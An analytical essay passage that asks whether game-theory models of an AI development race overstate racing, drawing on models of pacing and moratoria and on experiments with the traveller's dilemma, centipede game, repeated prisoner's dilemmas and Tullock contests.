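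Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Faster safety research helps mainly because firms then give up less growth by pacing. The pacing strategy still allows firms to race if they start too far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. Firms therefore have a reason to start pacing early, while the gap is small.

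The model so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is, but AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to rivals only when its developer deploys it. A firm that stops pacing can race unseen for the length of the lag, and it keeps the resulting lead even if its rival then races too. In the middle region, pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers and a constant hazard, the longest lag that permits pacing is about 0.2 units of time at a hazard of 0.7, and about 0.6 at a hazard of 0.9. Above the upper boundary, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag, because a firm would not want to exceed the safety threshold even in secret.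 Below the lower boundary, pacing is not an equilibrium even with no lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators who track their internal research, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In their model openness only helps, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news can lead a distrustful firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

### A moratorium between two states

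Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result in a much simpler model, where two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15% if it raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

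How much racing improves a state's chance of winning depends on technological uncertainty. With two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) and low uncertainty, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. Its average payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 if it pauses too. If its rival pauses, it therefore does better to pause when *C* is above about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If its rival races, it does better to pause only when *C* is above 8.9. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following ranges of *C* for two equally capable states.

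| | Only racing is an equilibrium | Both are equilibria | Only pausing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, low uncertainty** | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, higher uncertainty** | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| **Winner's advantage 0.7, low uncertainty** | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Mutual restraint can be guaranteed at a lower *C* when one state is more capable than the other. Suppose the stronger state would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, and the other assumptions are those of the first row. Both states race if *C* is below about 1. Between 1 and 3.7, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.7, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other, because the stronger state would pause whatever the weaker one did. With equal states, mutual restraint isn't guaranteed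 until *C* reaches 8.9.

On these numbers, a government that took extinction seriously would seem to have good reason to pause. But Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, because a government's decision depends on how it perceives the harm. A state that pauses in their model can still win the prize, so a mutual pause amounts to a slower and perfectly safe race. A moratorium that left nobody with superintelligence would have different payoffs. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that moves once and cannot observe a rival and respond.

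The game behind Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment has the same three regions. If players must choose between always Safe and always Unsafe, Unsafe is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 52%, both are equilibria from there to 92%, and Safe is the only equilibrium above that. The experiment compared maximum risks of 60% and 90%, which are both in the middle region, so Nash equilibrium alone does not predict that its participants would race.

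### When the size of the catastrophe matters

A sufficiently bad or likely catastrophe makes restraint possible in all these models except the variant of *Racing to Ruin* in which the danger persists. Tan, by contrast, concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. The catastrophe in Fudenberg and Koh's models is also shared, since it ends both firms' profits, but the models differ in what happens when a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, so waiting doesn't reduce the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rational rival stops when it learns that the other firm has stopped, and the danger ends. Tan's rival is in effect a crazy type, and a firm in *Racing to Ruin* would also race if it were certain of facing one.

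In the earlier example from Tan's model, waiting can be the better choice if the rival might also wait. When a catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by 300, going first yields −110 and letting the rival go first yields −150. Suppose a player who waits expects the rival to wait too with probability *p*, in which case both get 0. Waiting then yields −150(1 − *p*), which is better than −110 if *p* is above 27%. If the catastrophe is ten times as large, *p* only has to be above 3%. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the choice unless the rival is certain to go ahead.

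Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason not to strike first. He argues that holding back from AGI offers no such protection, because if the rival's AGI goes wrong, the catastrophe strikes both states. His model also starts with the race already under way, whereas *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes the situation before a race begins. In their model, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

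But the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are also in the middle of a race when they stop. Unlike Tan's players, they have time to respond to each other. Their technology advances gradually, and each can see the other stop before disaster becomes inevitable. In Tan's model, the first deployment settles the outcome. His assumption is more plausible if the decisive step is sudden and secret, and less plausible if dangerous capabilities arrive over months or years in which rivals can observe each other.

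Restraint can also be an equilibrium when nobody can get ahead. Gan considers an idealised form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then gain a lead, and each bears all the danger its own research adds, so the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. Real open-source releases fall well short of this because they are delayed and labs keep some of their research private.

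The first premise, that race models predict racing because they assume Nash play, is therefore wrong as a general claim. Racing, restraint or both can be equilibria, depending on the hazard, what rivals can see and what they believe about each other. So evidence that people depart from Nash equilibrium could mean that a model overstates racing or understates it. Where restraint is the equilibrium, players who fail to reason their way to it may race more than the model predicts. Where both are equilibria, the theory does not predict which will occur. Experiments could help to show which does, but that would not in itself mean that the model overstates racing.

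## The traveller's dilemma

The second premise is that people in comparable games race less than Nash equilibrium predicts. They race far less than predicted in some versions of the traveller's dilemma, but in others the prediction is accurate, even though the equilibrium is the same in every version.

The economist Kaushik Basu devised the traveller's dilemma in 1994. His Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma* describes two travellers whose airline damaged the identical antiques they were bringing home. The airline's manager doesn't know what the antiques cost, so he asks each traveller to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 without consulting the other. If the numbers match, each traveller receives that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower amount, plus $2 for the traveller who wrote it and minus $2 for the other. For example, claims of 46 and 100 pay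 $48 and $44.

### The undercutting argument

If both travellers plan to claim $100, either can get $101 by claiming $99 instead. If both plan to claim $99, either can get $100 by claiming $98. Let R be the size of the bonus and of the penalty. A traveller who undercuts a shared claim by the smallest possible step loses that step and gains R, so undercutting is profitable whenever R is larger than the step. Two different claims can't be an equilibrium either, because the traveller with the higher claim could avoid the penalty by matching the lower one. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to claim the minimum of $2, since neither can go lower and a traveller who claims more gets nothing.

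In principle, the travellers could arrive at a claim of 2 by reasoning alone. A claim of 99 never pays less than a claim of 100 and sometimes pays more, so neither should claim 100. Once both know this, the same argument rules out 99, then 98, and so on down to 2. But the argument takes 98 steps, and each traveller has to trust the other to complete them. A claim of 2 isn't a dominant strategy, because a higher claim does better against any rival who claims 4 or more. If the manager allowed only claims of 2 and 3, a claim of 2 would be dominant, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to set out the case for racing.

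The equilibrium stays at the minimum claim for any R above the smallest step between claims, as Holt explains in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. But R changes how much a player loses by guessing the rival's claim wrong. Suppose claims can run from 80 to 200 and the rival claims 150. A player then earns the following amounts.

| Player's claim | R = 5 | R = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **200 (the maximum)** | 145 | 70 |
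| **149 (the best reply)** | 154 | 229 |
| **80 (the equilibrium claim)** | 85 | 160 |

Against a rival who claims 150, a player who claims 200 earns 9 less than the best reply would at R = 5, and 159 less at R = 80. A player who claims 80 earns 69 less in both cases. Claiming too much therefore loses less than claiming too little when R is small, but more when R is large. If a player considers every rival claim from 80 to 200 equally likely, the claim with the highest expected payoff is 200 − 2R, which is 190 at R = 5. Once R reaches 60, it is the minimum claim of 80.

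### How people play

The best-known experiment, by Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt (1999), used these limits, in cents. Economics students at the University of Virginia played ten rounds in sessions of about 10 to 12 people, with a new random partner each round. R varied between sessions. Holt reports the following approximate averages.

| R, in cents | Average claim in round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
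| **5 and 10** | 180 | Slightly higher |
| **20 and 25** | Between 100 and 150 | Between 100 and 150 |
| **50** | Somewhat above 120 | Close to 80 |
| **80** | 120 | Close to 80 |

Nash equilibrium predicts a claim of 80 for every value of R and in every round. With a large R, it predicted the first round poorly and the last few rounds well. With a small R, it was off by about a dollar at the start, and the students' claims moved further from it as they gained experience.

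The difference does not come from who took part. In a class that Holt describes, ten pairs of students played ten rounds at R = 10, and their average claim rose from 137 in the first round to 146 in the last. The same students then played at R = 50, and their claims fell to 80 after several rounds.

At a low R, a player who always makes the equilibrium claim earns less than they could by claiming more. One pair in Holt's class faced claims of 195, 117, 117 and 100 in its first four rounds. It would have earned 360 cents by making the equilibrium claim of 80 every time, and 489 cents by claiming 200. Holt also put a version of the game online with R = 10. The rival claims came from a class of law students, who had claimed about 180 on average. A Nobel-winning economist who played this version kept his claims near 130 and earned about 25% less than a law student who had faced the same rivals.

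These players had several rounds to learn what others do. Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play only once, with claims from 180 to 300. At R = 5, about 80% claimed 290 or more. At R = 180, about 80% claimed 180, the equilibrium amount, according to *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. With a penalty that large, most people chose the equilibrium without any practice. A much larger web survey by the economist Ariel Rubinstein used the same limits and R = 5, and found a similar pattern, though no money was at stake. Scientific American reports that of about 2,500 respondents from seven countries, 55% chose 300 and fewer than one in seven chose 180.

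In one experiment, most game theorists also claimed high amounts, which suggests that such claims don't come only from misunderstanding the game. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, invited members of the Game Theory Society to play Basu's original version and included his 1994 paper with the invitation. Each of the 51 entrants submitted a strategy to play against all the others, and one entrant, drawn at random, would win 20 times their average payoff. Of the 45 who submitted a single number, three chose 2, while 38 chose between 90 and 100. The winner had averaged $85 and received $1,700. A player who claimed 2 could have averaged at most $4, for a prize of $80.

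Most of these experts chose well given what the others claimed. Someone who was neither generous nor confused could reasonably claim 97 if they expected most of the others to claim something similar. This does not explain the ten who chose 100, since 99 can never do worse. Basu suggests that many people don't want to let the other traveller down for the sake of one more dollar.

### High claims when the penalty is large

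When R is large, high claims look more like mistakes. In *Cooperating Over Losses and Competing Over Gains*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2017) had students in Toulouse play with claims between 3 and 8 euros and R at 3 euros, which is 60% of the range. Some played for gains. Others received 11 euros in cash beforehand and claimed between −8 and −3, so they stood to lose part of it. Any pair of choices led to the same final earnings in both versions.

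In the first experiment, 34 students played for gains and 32 for losses. By the fifth round, the average claim was 3.51 euros in the gain version and 4.96 euros in the loss version, after adding back the 11 euros. A second experiment, with 36 students playing for gains and 42 for losses, ran for ten rounds. Claims were again higher in the loss version at first, but both groups had converged on the equilibrium by the end.

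Generosity does not seem to explain why students claimed more when they faced losses. They were about equally generous when dividing 8 euros with a partner and when dividing a loss of 8 euros. But those who faced losses took more risks in a choice between lotteries, and they scored 4.2 out of 8 on a quiz about the game, compared with 5.9 for the others. In the last five rounds, the students who still claimed more than the minimum were mainly those with low quiz scores.

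The students also played against a computer that picked claims at random. Claiming the minimum of 3 euros maximises expected earnings against such an opponent, because R is more than half of the range. The students claimed an average of 4.94 euros in the gain version and 5.57 in the loss version. Optimism about a human rival cannot explain these higher claims, because the opponent was a computer.

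When Ispano and Schwardmann cut R to 0.5 euros, claims rose in both versions. People's restraint thus seems to have different causes at small and large R. At a small R, even experts claim high amounts and profit from it, whereas high claims at a large R come partly from errors and an appetite for risk, and they fall as players gain experience.

Claims can start low even when R is low. In *The focal point in the Traveller's Dilemma* (Morone and Morone, 2014), students in Bari played ten rounds with the same partner, with claims from 40 to 200 and 20 students in each treatment. At R = 2, the median claim in the first round was only 99.5. Students in a second group had each just earned 200 in an unrelated task, which the experimenters expected to draw claims towards 200, but their median first claim at R = 2 was 42, almost the equilibrium. R had a clearer effect on how claims changed over the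 rounds. At R = 2, they rose by about 4 a round in the first group and 10 in the second, while at R = 40 they fell by about 5 and 2 respectively.

These experiments show that equilibrium predicts players' choices badly when they lose little by being undercut and well when they lose a lot, at least after some practice. Theories in which people make mistakes or reason only a few steps ahead can account for this.

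### The penalty in an AI race

In an AI race, a developer's claim corresponds to how careful it is, for example how many months it tests a model before release. R corresponds to the value of leading, which is how much a developer gains and its rival loses when the developer is slightly less careful than the rival, and therefore slightly faster.

In price competition, R can be small or large. Holt describes an experiment in which two sellers set prices and the cheaper one won the customers who compared prices. The other seller had to match the lower price, but kept the customers who didn't compare. The equilibrium price equals the cost of production however few customers compare prices, because a tiny price cut always wins some extra sales. In the experiment, though, prices depended strongly on how much business the cheaper seller gained. For AI companies, R would be small if most users would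 stay with a system when a rival's became slightly better, and large if they would all switch or if the first company to build AGI could dominate the rest.

Armstrong and colleagues' model is close to a traveller's dilemma when two teams are equally capable. The less careful team then wins, and its safety level determines the chance that its AI works. Suppose equally careful teams each win half the time. If both set their safety at 0.5, and one lowers its level to 0.49, the average payoffs are as follows.

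| | Enmity 0.1 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Each team, if both choose 0.5** | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| **The team that trims to 0.49** | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| **The team that stays at 0.5** | 0.44 | 0 |

Enmity plays the same role in the race model as R does in the traveller's dilemma. When enmity is 0.1, a team gains about 3% by undercutting its rival on safety and loses about 7% if its rival undercuts. When enmity is 1, the race is winner-takes-all, and a team nearly doubles its payoff by undercutting and loses everything if its rival does. Yet the Nash equilibrium for two teams that know they are level is zero safety in both cases, just as the lowest claim is the equilibrium of the traveller's dilemma at any R above the smallest step. The experiments give good reason to doubt this prediction at enmity 0.1 and much less reason at enmity 1.

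The traveller's dilemma experiments count against the claim that race models overstate racing. Many of the more alarming models, including those of Han and colleagues and of Tan, give the winner far more than the loser, and the experiments suggest that people will learn to undercut each other if leading really is worth that much. A critic can reasonably object to the payoffs, saying that these models exaggerate the value of leading, but the traveller's dilemma provides no evidence for that objection.

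R need not be large on both sides to bring claims down. *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma* (Moro, Auday and Tohmé, 2018) reports earlier experiments in which sharply raising only the bonus or only the penalty was enough. By analogy, a huge prize for the leader could set off a race even if the follower would lose little by coming second.

The players may also have different amounts at stake. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* (Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, 2011) varied a player's own R separately from the rival's. When both rose together, the player's own R accounted for the entire fall in claims. Raising only the rival's R also lowered the player's claims if the player's own R was low, but had no significant effect if the player's own R was high. A developer with little to gain from leading might therefore still cut corners if its rival had a lot to gain. Players also predicted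 their rivals' claims poorly when the two had different values of R, and unequal stakes are probably normal for AI companies and states.

### Where the analogy breaks down

In the traveller's dilemma, each player makes one final claim before learning the rival's. Basu thinks the game helps explain how an arms race leads, in small steps, to ever worse outcomes, but the players take those steps only in their heads. In a real race, each cut in safety takes time, and a rival that notices it can respond before the race is over. Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models depends on firms observing and responding to each other in this way, so a game without visible progress cannot test it. Even in the repeated experiments, players can respond only in the next round, when they usually face a different opponent.

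The order of moves can also affect play, even when in theory it should make no difference. In Capra, Holt and Lin's *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025), one player claimed before the other, but the second could not see the first claim. Among first movers, 37% chose the equilibrium claim, compared with 15% of second movers. On a scale from 4 to 8, first movers claimed 5.57 on average and second movers 6.14. If people play differently merely because they know who went first, it is risky to apply the exact numbers from these experiments to a race in which rivals act at different times and can see part of what the others do.

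How often the game is played also matters. In the Virginia experiment, claims at R = 80 started a third of the way up the range and took several rounds to reach the minimum. Companies get similar practice by releasing one model after another. In a one-off race to AGI, they might show more restraint than equilibrium predicts. Goeree and Holt's one-shot result at R = 180 suggests they would show much less restraint if the prize were large enough.

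The largest difference is that a catastrophe in an AI race could destroy the leader's prize along with everything else, whereas nothing terrible happens in the traveller's dilemma when both players claim the minimum. Each still receives 80 cents, and a player who undercuts the other collects the full bonus however low the claims are. In the example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, the bonus for undercutting is half the enmity multiplied by the winner's safety level, so it shrinks towards zero as the teams abandon their precautions. Developers who understood this would have a reason for restraint that players of the traveller's dilemma lack, although it doesn't change the model's equilibrium. Ispano and Schwardmann's students were more restrained when they faced losses, but this is limited evidence of how developers would respond to a possible catastrophe, because the students could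 lose at most the 11 euros they had just received, and one player's low claim could not wipe out both players' money.

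## The centipede game and repeated dilemmas

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. Unlike players in the traveller's dilemma, who each commit to a claim without seeing the other's, players in this game take turns and see every move. The equilibrium again leaves both players with very little, and people seldom play it.

The centipede game starts with two pots of money, one four times as large as the other. Player A can take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the smaller one to player B, or pass, which doubles both pots and gives B the same choice. The original version allowed a hundred passes, hence the name. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) used a version with only four moves.

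```
  A ---pass--->  B ---pass--->  A ---pass--->  B ---pass---> $6.40, $1.60
  |              |              |              |
 take           take           take           take
  |              |              |              |
$0.40, $0.10   $0.20, $0.80   $1.60, $0.40   $0.80, $3.20
```

At the last move, B gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so B takes. A can foresee this, so at the third move A takes $1.60 rather than be left with $0.80. B can foresee that, so at the second move B takes $0.80 rather than be left with $0.40. A should therefore take $0.40 at the first move, because passing would bring only $0.20. The players get $0.50 between them, although they could have had $8.

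An AI race resembles this game if restraint makes AI safer, and so more valuable to everyone, but either company can break away at any time and keep most of the value. Passing represents restraint, and taking represents racing.

### How students play

McKelvey and Palfrey had students at Caltech and Pasadena City College play about ten games each, always against a new opponent. Some played the four-move game, some played it with all the payoffs quadrupled, and others played a six-move game in which the larger pot could grow to $25.60. The table gives the share of games that ended at each move.

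| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | Nobody took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four moves** | 7% | 36% | 37% | 15% | – | – | 5% |
| **Four moves, high stakes** | 15% | 37% | 32% | 11% | – | – | 5% |
| **Six moves** | 1% | 6% | 20% | 38% | 25% | 8% | 1% |

Very few games ended where equilibrium predicts, but players became more willing to take the money as the pots grew. In the four-move game with ordinary stakes, the chance that a player would take when given the choice rose from 7% at the first move to about 75% at the last. The shares in the table imply that first movers who passed in that game earned about $1.20 on average, three times what they would have earned by taking at once.

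*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, reports that only one of the 138 students took the money at every opportunity and nine never took it. Later games in a session tended to end sooner, as players who had lost the larger pot became quicker to take it. Play moved towards equilibrium somewhat faster when Cox and James repeated and varied the experiment in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015).

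Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) reviewed the experiments since 1992 and found frequent cooperation except under extreme conditions. Payoffs were among the strongest influences on cooperation. An earlier experimental paper, *Competitive centipede games* (Krockow, Pulford and Colman, 2015), found that people cooperate less if both players get nothing when nobody takes the money, or if the gap between the players' payoffs is large. An AI company would face something like the first condition if it expected a third developer to win whenever it and its main rival both held back. A winner-takes-all prize is an extreme case of the second. McKelvey and Palfrey's game is less harsh in both respects, since the player who misses the larger pot still gets a fifth of the money.

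### Chess players

Students might pass because they can't reason backwards. Two teams of economists tested chess players, who have more practice at it, and got opposite results. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of chess players took the money at the first move when they faced another chess player. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first did. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, recruited 206 players at two American tournaments for a six-move game in which the larger pot started at $4 and could reach $256. Only 3.9% of first movers took the money at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did.

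Levitt and colleagues meant their game to directly replicate the other team's field experiment, but it differed in two ways. Their players had to infer that the opponent was another chess player, which they probably did, since the experimenters had rented rooms in the tournament hotels. Each pair also played two other games together, but this seems to have mattered little, because only 1.9% of the pairs who began with the centipede game ended it at the first move. Neither difference looks large enough to explain the gap.

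Palacios-Huerta and Volij attribute their result to what players believe about each other. They argue that chess experts reason backwards out of habit and expect other experts to do the same. A laboratory experiment, which Levitt and colleagues did not try to replicate, supports the point about beliefs. Chess players who faced each other over ten games with changing opponents converged quickly on the equilibrium, while students who faced each other did not. The equilibrium outcome was ten times as common when students faced chess players as when they faced other students.

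Levitt and colleagues answer that the centipede game is a poor test of backward induction, and they support this with their two other games. In one, the players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can't lose, because the opponent can only raise it to between 91 and 99. The same reasoning leads back to 80, 70 and eventually 10. The winner gets everything, so trust and generosity play no part. In 57% of pairs, one player reached 10 and made no mistake afterwards. In the other game, players could add up to 10, which changed the winning totals to 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of pairs solved it at the first move.

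Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. Over the whole game, the fifteen took the money at only 17% of their opportunities, so an inability to reason backwards doesn't explain their passing. Passing was the profitable choice at every move except the last. First movers who passed at the start gave up $4 and earned $44.85 on average.

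Self-interest does not explain everything, because 7 of the 19 players who reached the last move passed there too, even though doing so was certain to cost them $64. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing draws or splitting prize money in advance. One Grandmaster told them he would have stopped against an enemy who might use the money to hurt him, but he trusted this opponent as a friend.

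Nobody has fully explained why the two groups of experts played so differently, but in both cases the sensible move depended on what the opponent was likely to do. Passing is profitable if the opponent will pass too, but it loses money against Grandmasters who always take. An AI company's strategic skill is therefore little help in predicting whether it will race unless we also know what it expects its rivals to do. The Grandmaster's remark about enemies is also a warning, because races in Armstrong and colleagues' model become more dangerous as enmity rises, and rival states may be less friendly than two chess players at the same tournament.

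The number games are also relevant to models in which backward induction produces restraint, such as *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms must reason back two steps to stop at the threshold. In pairs where neither player had yet solved the game, about three quarters of the players who could reach 90 did so, but only about a quarter of those who could reach 80 did. These players were probably weaker than average, since their pairs had failed to solve the game earlier. Even so, if chess players can miss an argument this short, firms might miss the one for stopping.

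### A reputation for restraint

Players' expectations of each other can make cooperation rational in a game with a known end. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that B sees a small chance that A is a "tit-for-tat" player, who starts with Safe and then copies B's previous move. Otherwise, A maximises its own payoff.

If a self-interested A plays Unsafe when a tit-for-tat player would have played Safe, B learns that A is self-interested. The usual backward induction then applies, and both play Unsafe to the end. A would give up all future cooperation for one round's gain, so as long as many rounds remain, A does better to copy B's moves as a tit-for-tat player would. B can work out that A will do this, so B also does better to play Safe until the end is near.

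Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player plays Unsafe. The limit depends on the payoffs and on the chance of a tit-for-tat player, but not on the length of the game. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, while a player who races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs and a 10% chance of a tit-for-tat player, a self-interested A is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 122 rounds remain. The proof therefore guarantees no cooperation in a ten-round game, but players should cooperate more than it guarantees. In one of the paper's own examples, the limit allows Unsafe play in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the final round.

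Cooperation can survive even if B knows that A is self-interested, as long as A isn't sure that B knows. A then keeps pretending otherwise in case B believes it, and B plays along because both gain from it. Cooperation collapses only when A's self-interest is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

The result depends on the kind of doubt. In another version of the model, each player thinks the other might have stag hunt payoffs, meaning that it prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is racing throughout. If only one player has this doubt, racing throughout is the only equilibrium. Two AI companies that each think the other might sincerely want a slowdown could therefore hold back, or could race anyway because neither expects the other to hold back.

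McKelvey and Palfrey explained their centipede results in a similar way. If a few players are altruists who always pass, selfish players have a reason to pass early on and take later, when the pots are larger. This explanation fitted the data well, but a further experiment weakened it. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey changed the game so that the pots started equal and each pass moved money from one to the other without increasing the total. An altruist has no reason to pass in that game, but more than half of the games went beyond the first move, as Engineering & Science reports. Play ended much sooner than in the original game. The three researchers then accounted for both experiments with a model in which people make mistakes and know that others make them too.

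The reputation model has done better in the prisoner's dilemma. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested it directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. To that extent, people who cooperate in a finite game are playing an equilibrium of a game in which players are unsure about each other. A race model that leaves out this uncertainty may overstate racing, but the modeller can add it and still assume Nash play. Adding uncertainty can also make racing more likely, as in Fudenberg and Koh's work, where players think a rival might never stop.

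### When nobody knows the last round

If players don't know which round will be the last, cooperation can be an equilibrium even when they have no doubts about each other's character. Experimenters create this situation by telling subjects the chance that each round will be followed by another. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. Subjects usually played many repeated games, each with a new partner.

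The table shows the estimated share of subjects who cooperate in the first round of a game. It assumes that a player earns more by defecting against a cooperator than from joint cooperation, and less by cooperating alone than from joint defection, in each case by half the difference between the payoffs for joint cooperation and joint defection. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one third.

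| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10.5%** | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| **50%** | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| **89.5%** | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly react to the chance of another round, but with experience they react strongly, in the direction theory predicts. Across all the payoffs in the data, 17% of subjects cooperated in the first round of their fifteenth game when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 53% when it could.

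These experiments are poor evidence against Nash equilibrium, although people often draw optimism about human cooperation from them. Most of the cooperation occurs where it can be an equilibrium. The clearest sign of more restraint than theory predicts is the 17%, which is half the figure in the first game. The 53% is also consistent with theory, since racing is an equilibrium in those games too. But anyone who had assumed that players would settle on the better equilibrium, as economists often do, would have greatly overstated restraint.

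The loss from cooperating alone matters, although it doesn't affect whether cooperation can be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette explain this by uncertainty about the other player. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 4 and 0, suppose that the other player either cooperates until someone defects or always defects. If the chance of another round is 50%, the lowest at which cooperation can be an equilibrium, a player must be certain that the other will cooperate to justify cooperating. At 75%, an even chance that the other will cooperate is enough, and at 90%, a one-in-five chance is enough.

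Cooperation is common only when it is the better choice even for players who seriously doubt that their partner will cooperate. In one set of games where both payoffs and horizon were favourable, 86% of subjects cooperated at the start of the seventh game. Very few did so in another set, where cooperation was still an equilibrium but a player who cooperated alone lost eight times what joint cooperation would have gained. An AI company risks a similar loss if it slows down and its rival does not. These results suggest that a company that thinks it would lose everything in that case will race even when a cooperative equilibrium exists.

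### When players know the last round

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-examines data from five earlier experiments with a known last round and reports a new, larger one. In the new experiment, subjects played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either relatively easy or difficult.

In the eight-round game with the easier payoffs, first-round cooperation rose with experience and settled near 90%, while last-round cooperation fell towards zero. Cooperation lasted about six rounds before dropping sharply in early games, but only four or five in later ones. Subjects gradually learned to cooperate until some chosen round, as long as their partner did too, and then defect. Once people play like this, each player can gain by defecting one round before the partner does, so defection slowly moves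 towards the start of the game. Even after 30 games it had not reached the first round, and simulations by Embrey and colleagues suggest that a good deal of cooperation can survive much longer experience.

Earlier experimenters had disagreed over whether people learn to cooperate or to defect in this game. Embrey and colleagues found that people get better at starting cooperation but also learn to end it earlier, so average cooperation can rise or fall depending on which they learn faster.

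Longer games also produce more cooperation at the start, which many researchers had attributed to the difficulty of reasoning back through more rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing the difficult eight-round game with the easy four-round game. They had chosen the payoffs so that in both games cooperation was worth trying if a player saw at least about a 40% chance that their partner would cooperate. First-round cooperation was similar in the two games, mostly between 40% and 60%, even though the eight-round game takes twice as many steps to solve. A long horizon seems to help mainly because there is more to gain from cooperating, and companies with better strategists would have that incentive as much as students do.

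### How a race ends

Nobody knows when an AI race will end, so it seems to belong with the games that have no known end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even in a finite game, cooperation can be an equilibrium after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. A model that rules out restraint because the race must end some day therefore assumes more certainty about its length than companies have.

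But in the laboratory a random draw ends the game, whatever the players have done. In a race to a decisive finish, a player can end the game by winning, and there may be no later round in which to punish that player for breaking away. Suppose two firms have the same payoffs as before, with a 90% chance of another round. Continued restraint is worth an average of 30 points to each. A firm that breaks away gets 4 points and then 2 in every later round, for an average total of 22, so it does better to hold back. Now suppose breaking away might also win the race immediately, with a prize of 100 points in place of any later rounds. If the chance of this is above about 10%, breaking away becomes the better choice. The repeated-game experiments are therefore a better guide to a long competition over successive products than to a short race for a decisive lead.

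Firms may also come to believe, with each new system, that fewer rounds remain. With these payoffs, joint restraint stops being an equilibrium once they put the chance of another round below one half. The firms' situation would come to resemble the games with a known end, where people cooperate for most of the game and then defect. On average over the whole race, they would race much less than backward induction predicts. But if the most advanced systems are also the most dangerous, a few unsafe months at the end could matter more than years of earlier restraint.

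## Contests and coordination games, where people often do worse

The traveller's dilemma and the centipede game have equilibria so bad for the players that almost any departure from them leaves the group better off. In contests, where players pay for a chance to win a prize, people who depart from equilibrium usually spend more, which leaves the group worse off.

### Spending too much on a prize

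In the standard model, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, two players compete for a prize worth *V*. If one spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*) and gets, on average,

*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

An extra dollar raises this player's expected winnings by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², so the player should keep spending until that amount falls to one dollar. In equilibrium both players spend the same, and setting *x* equal to *y* gives *V*/(4*x*) = 1, or *x* = *V*/4. For a prize of $100, each spends $25, wins half the time and comes out $25 ahead on average. If they could agree to spend almost nothing, each would come out nearly $50 ahead, so the equilibrium is already wasteful.

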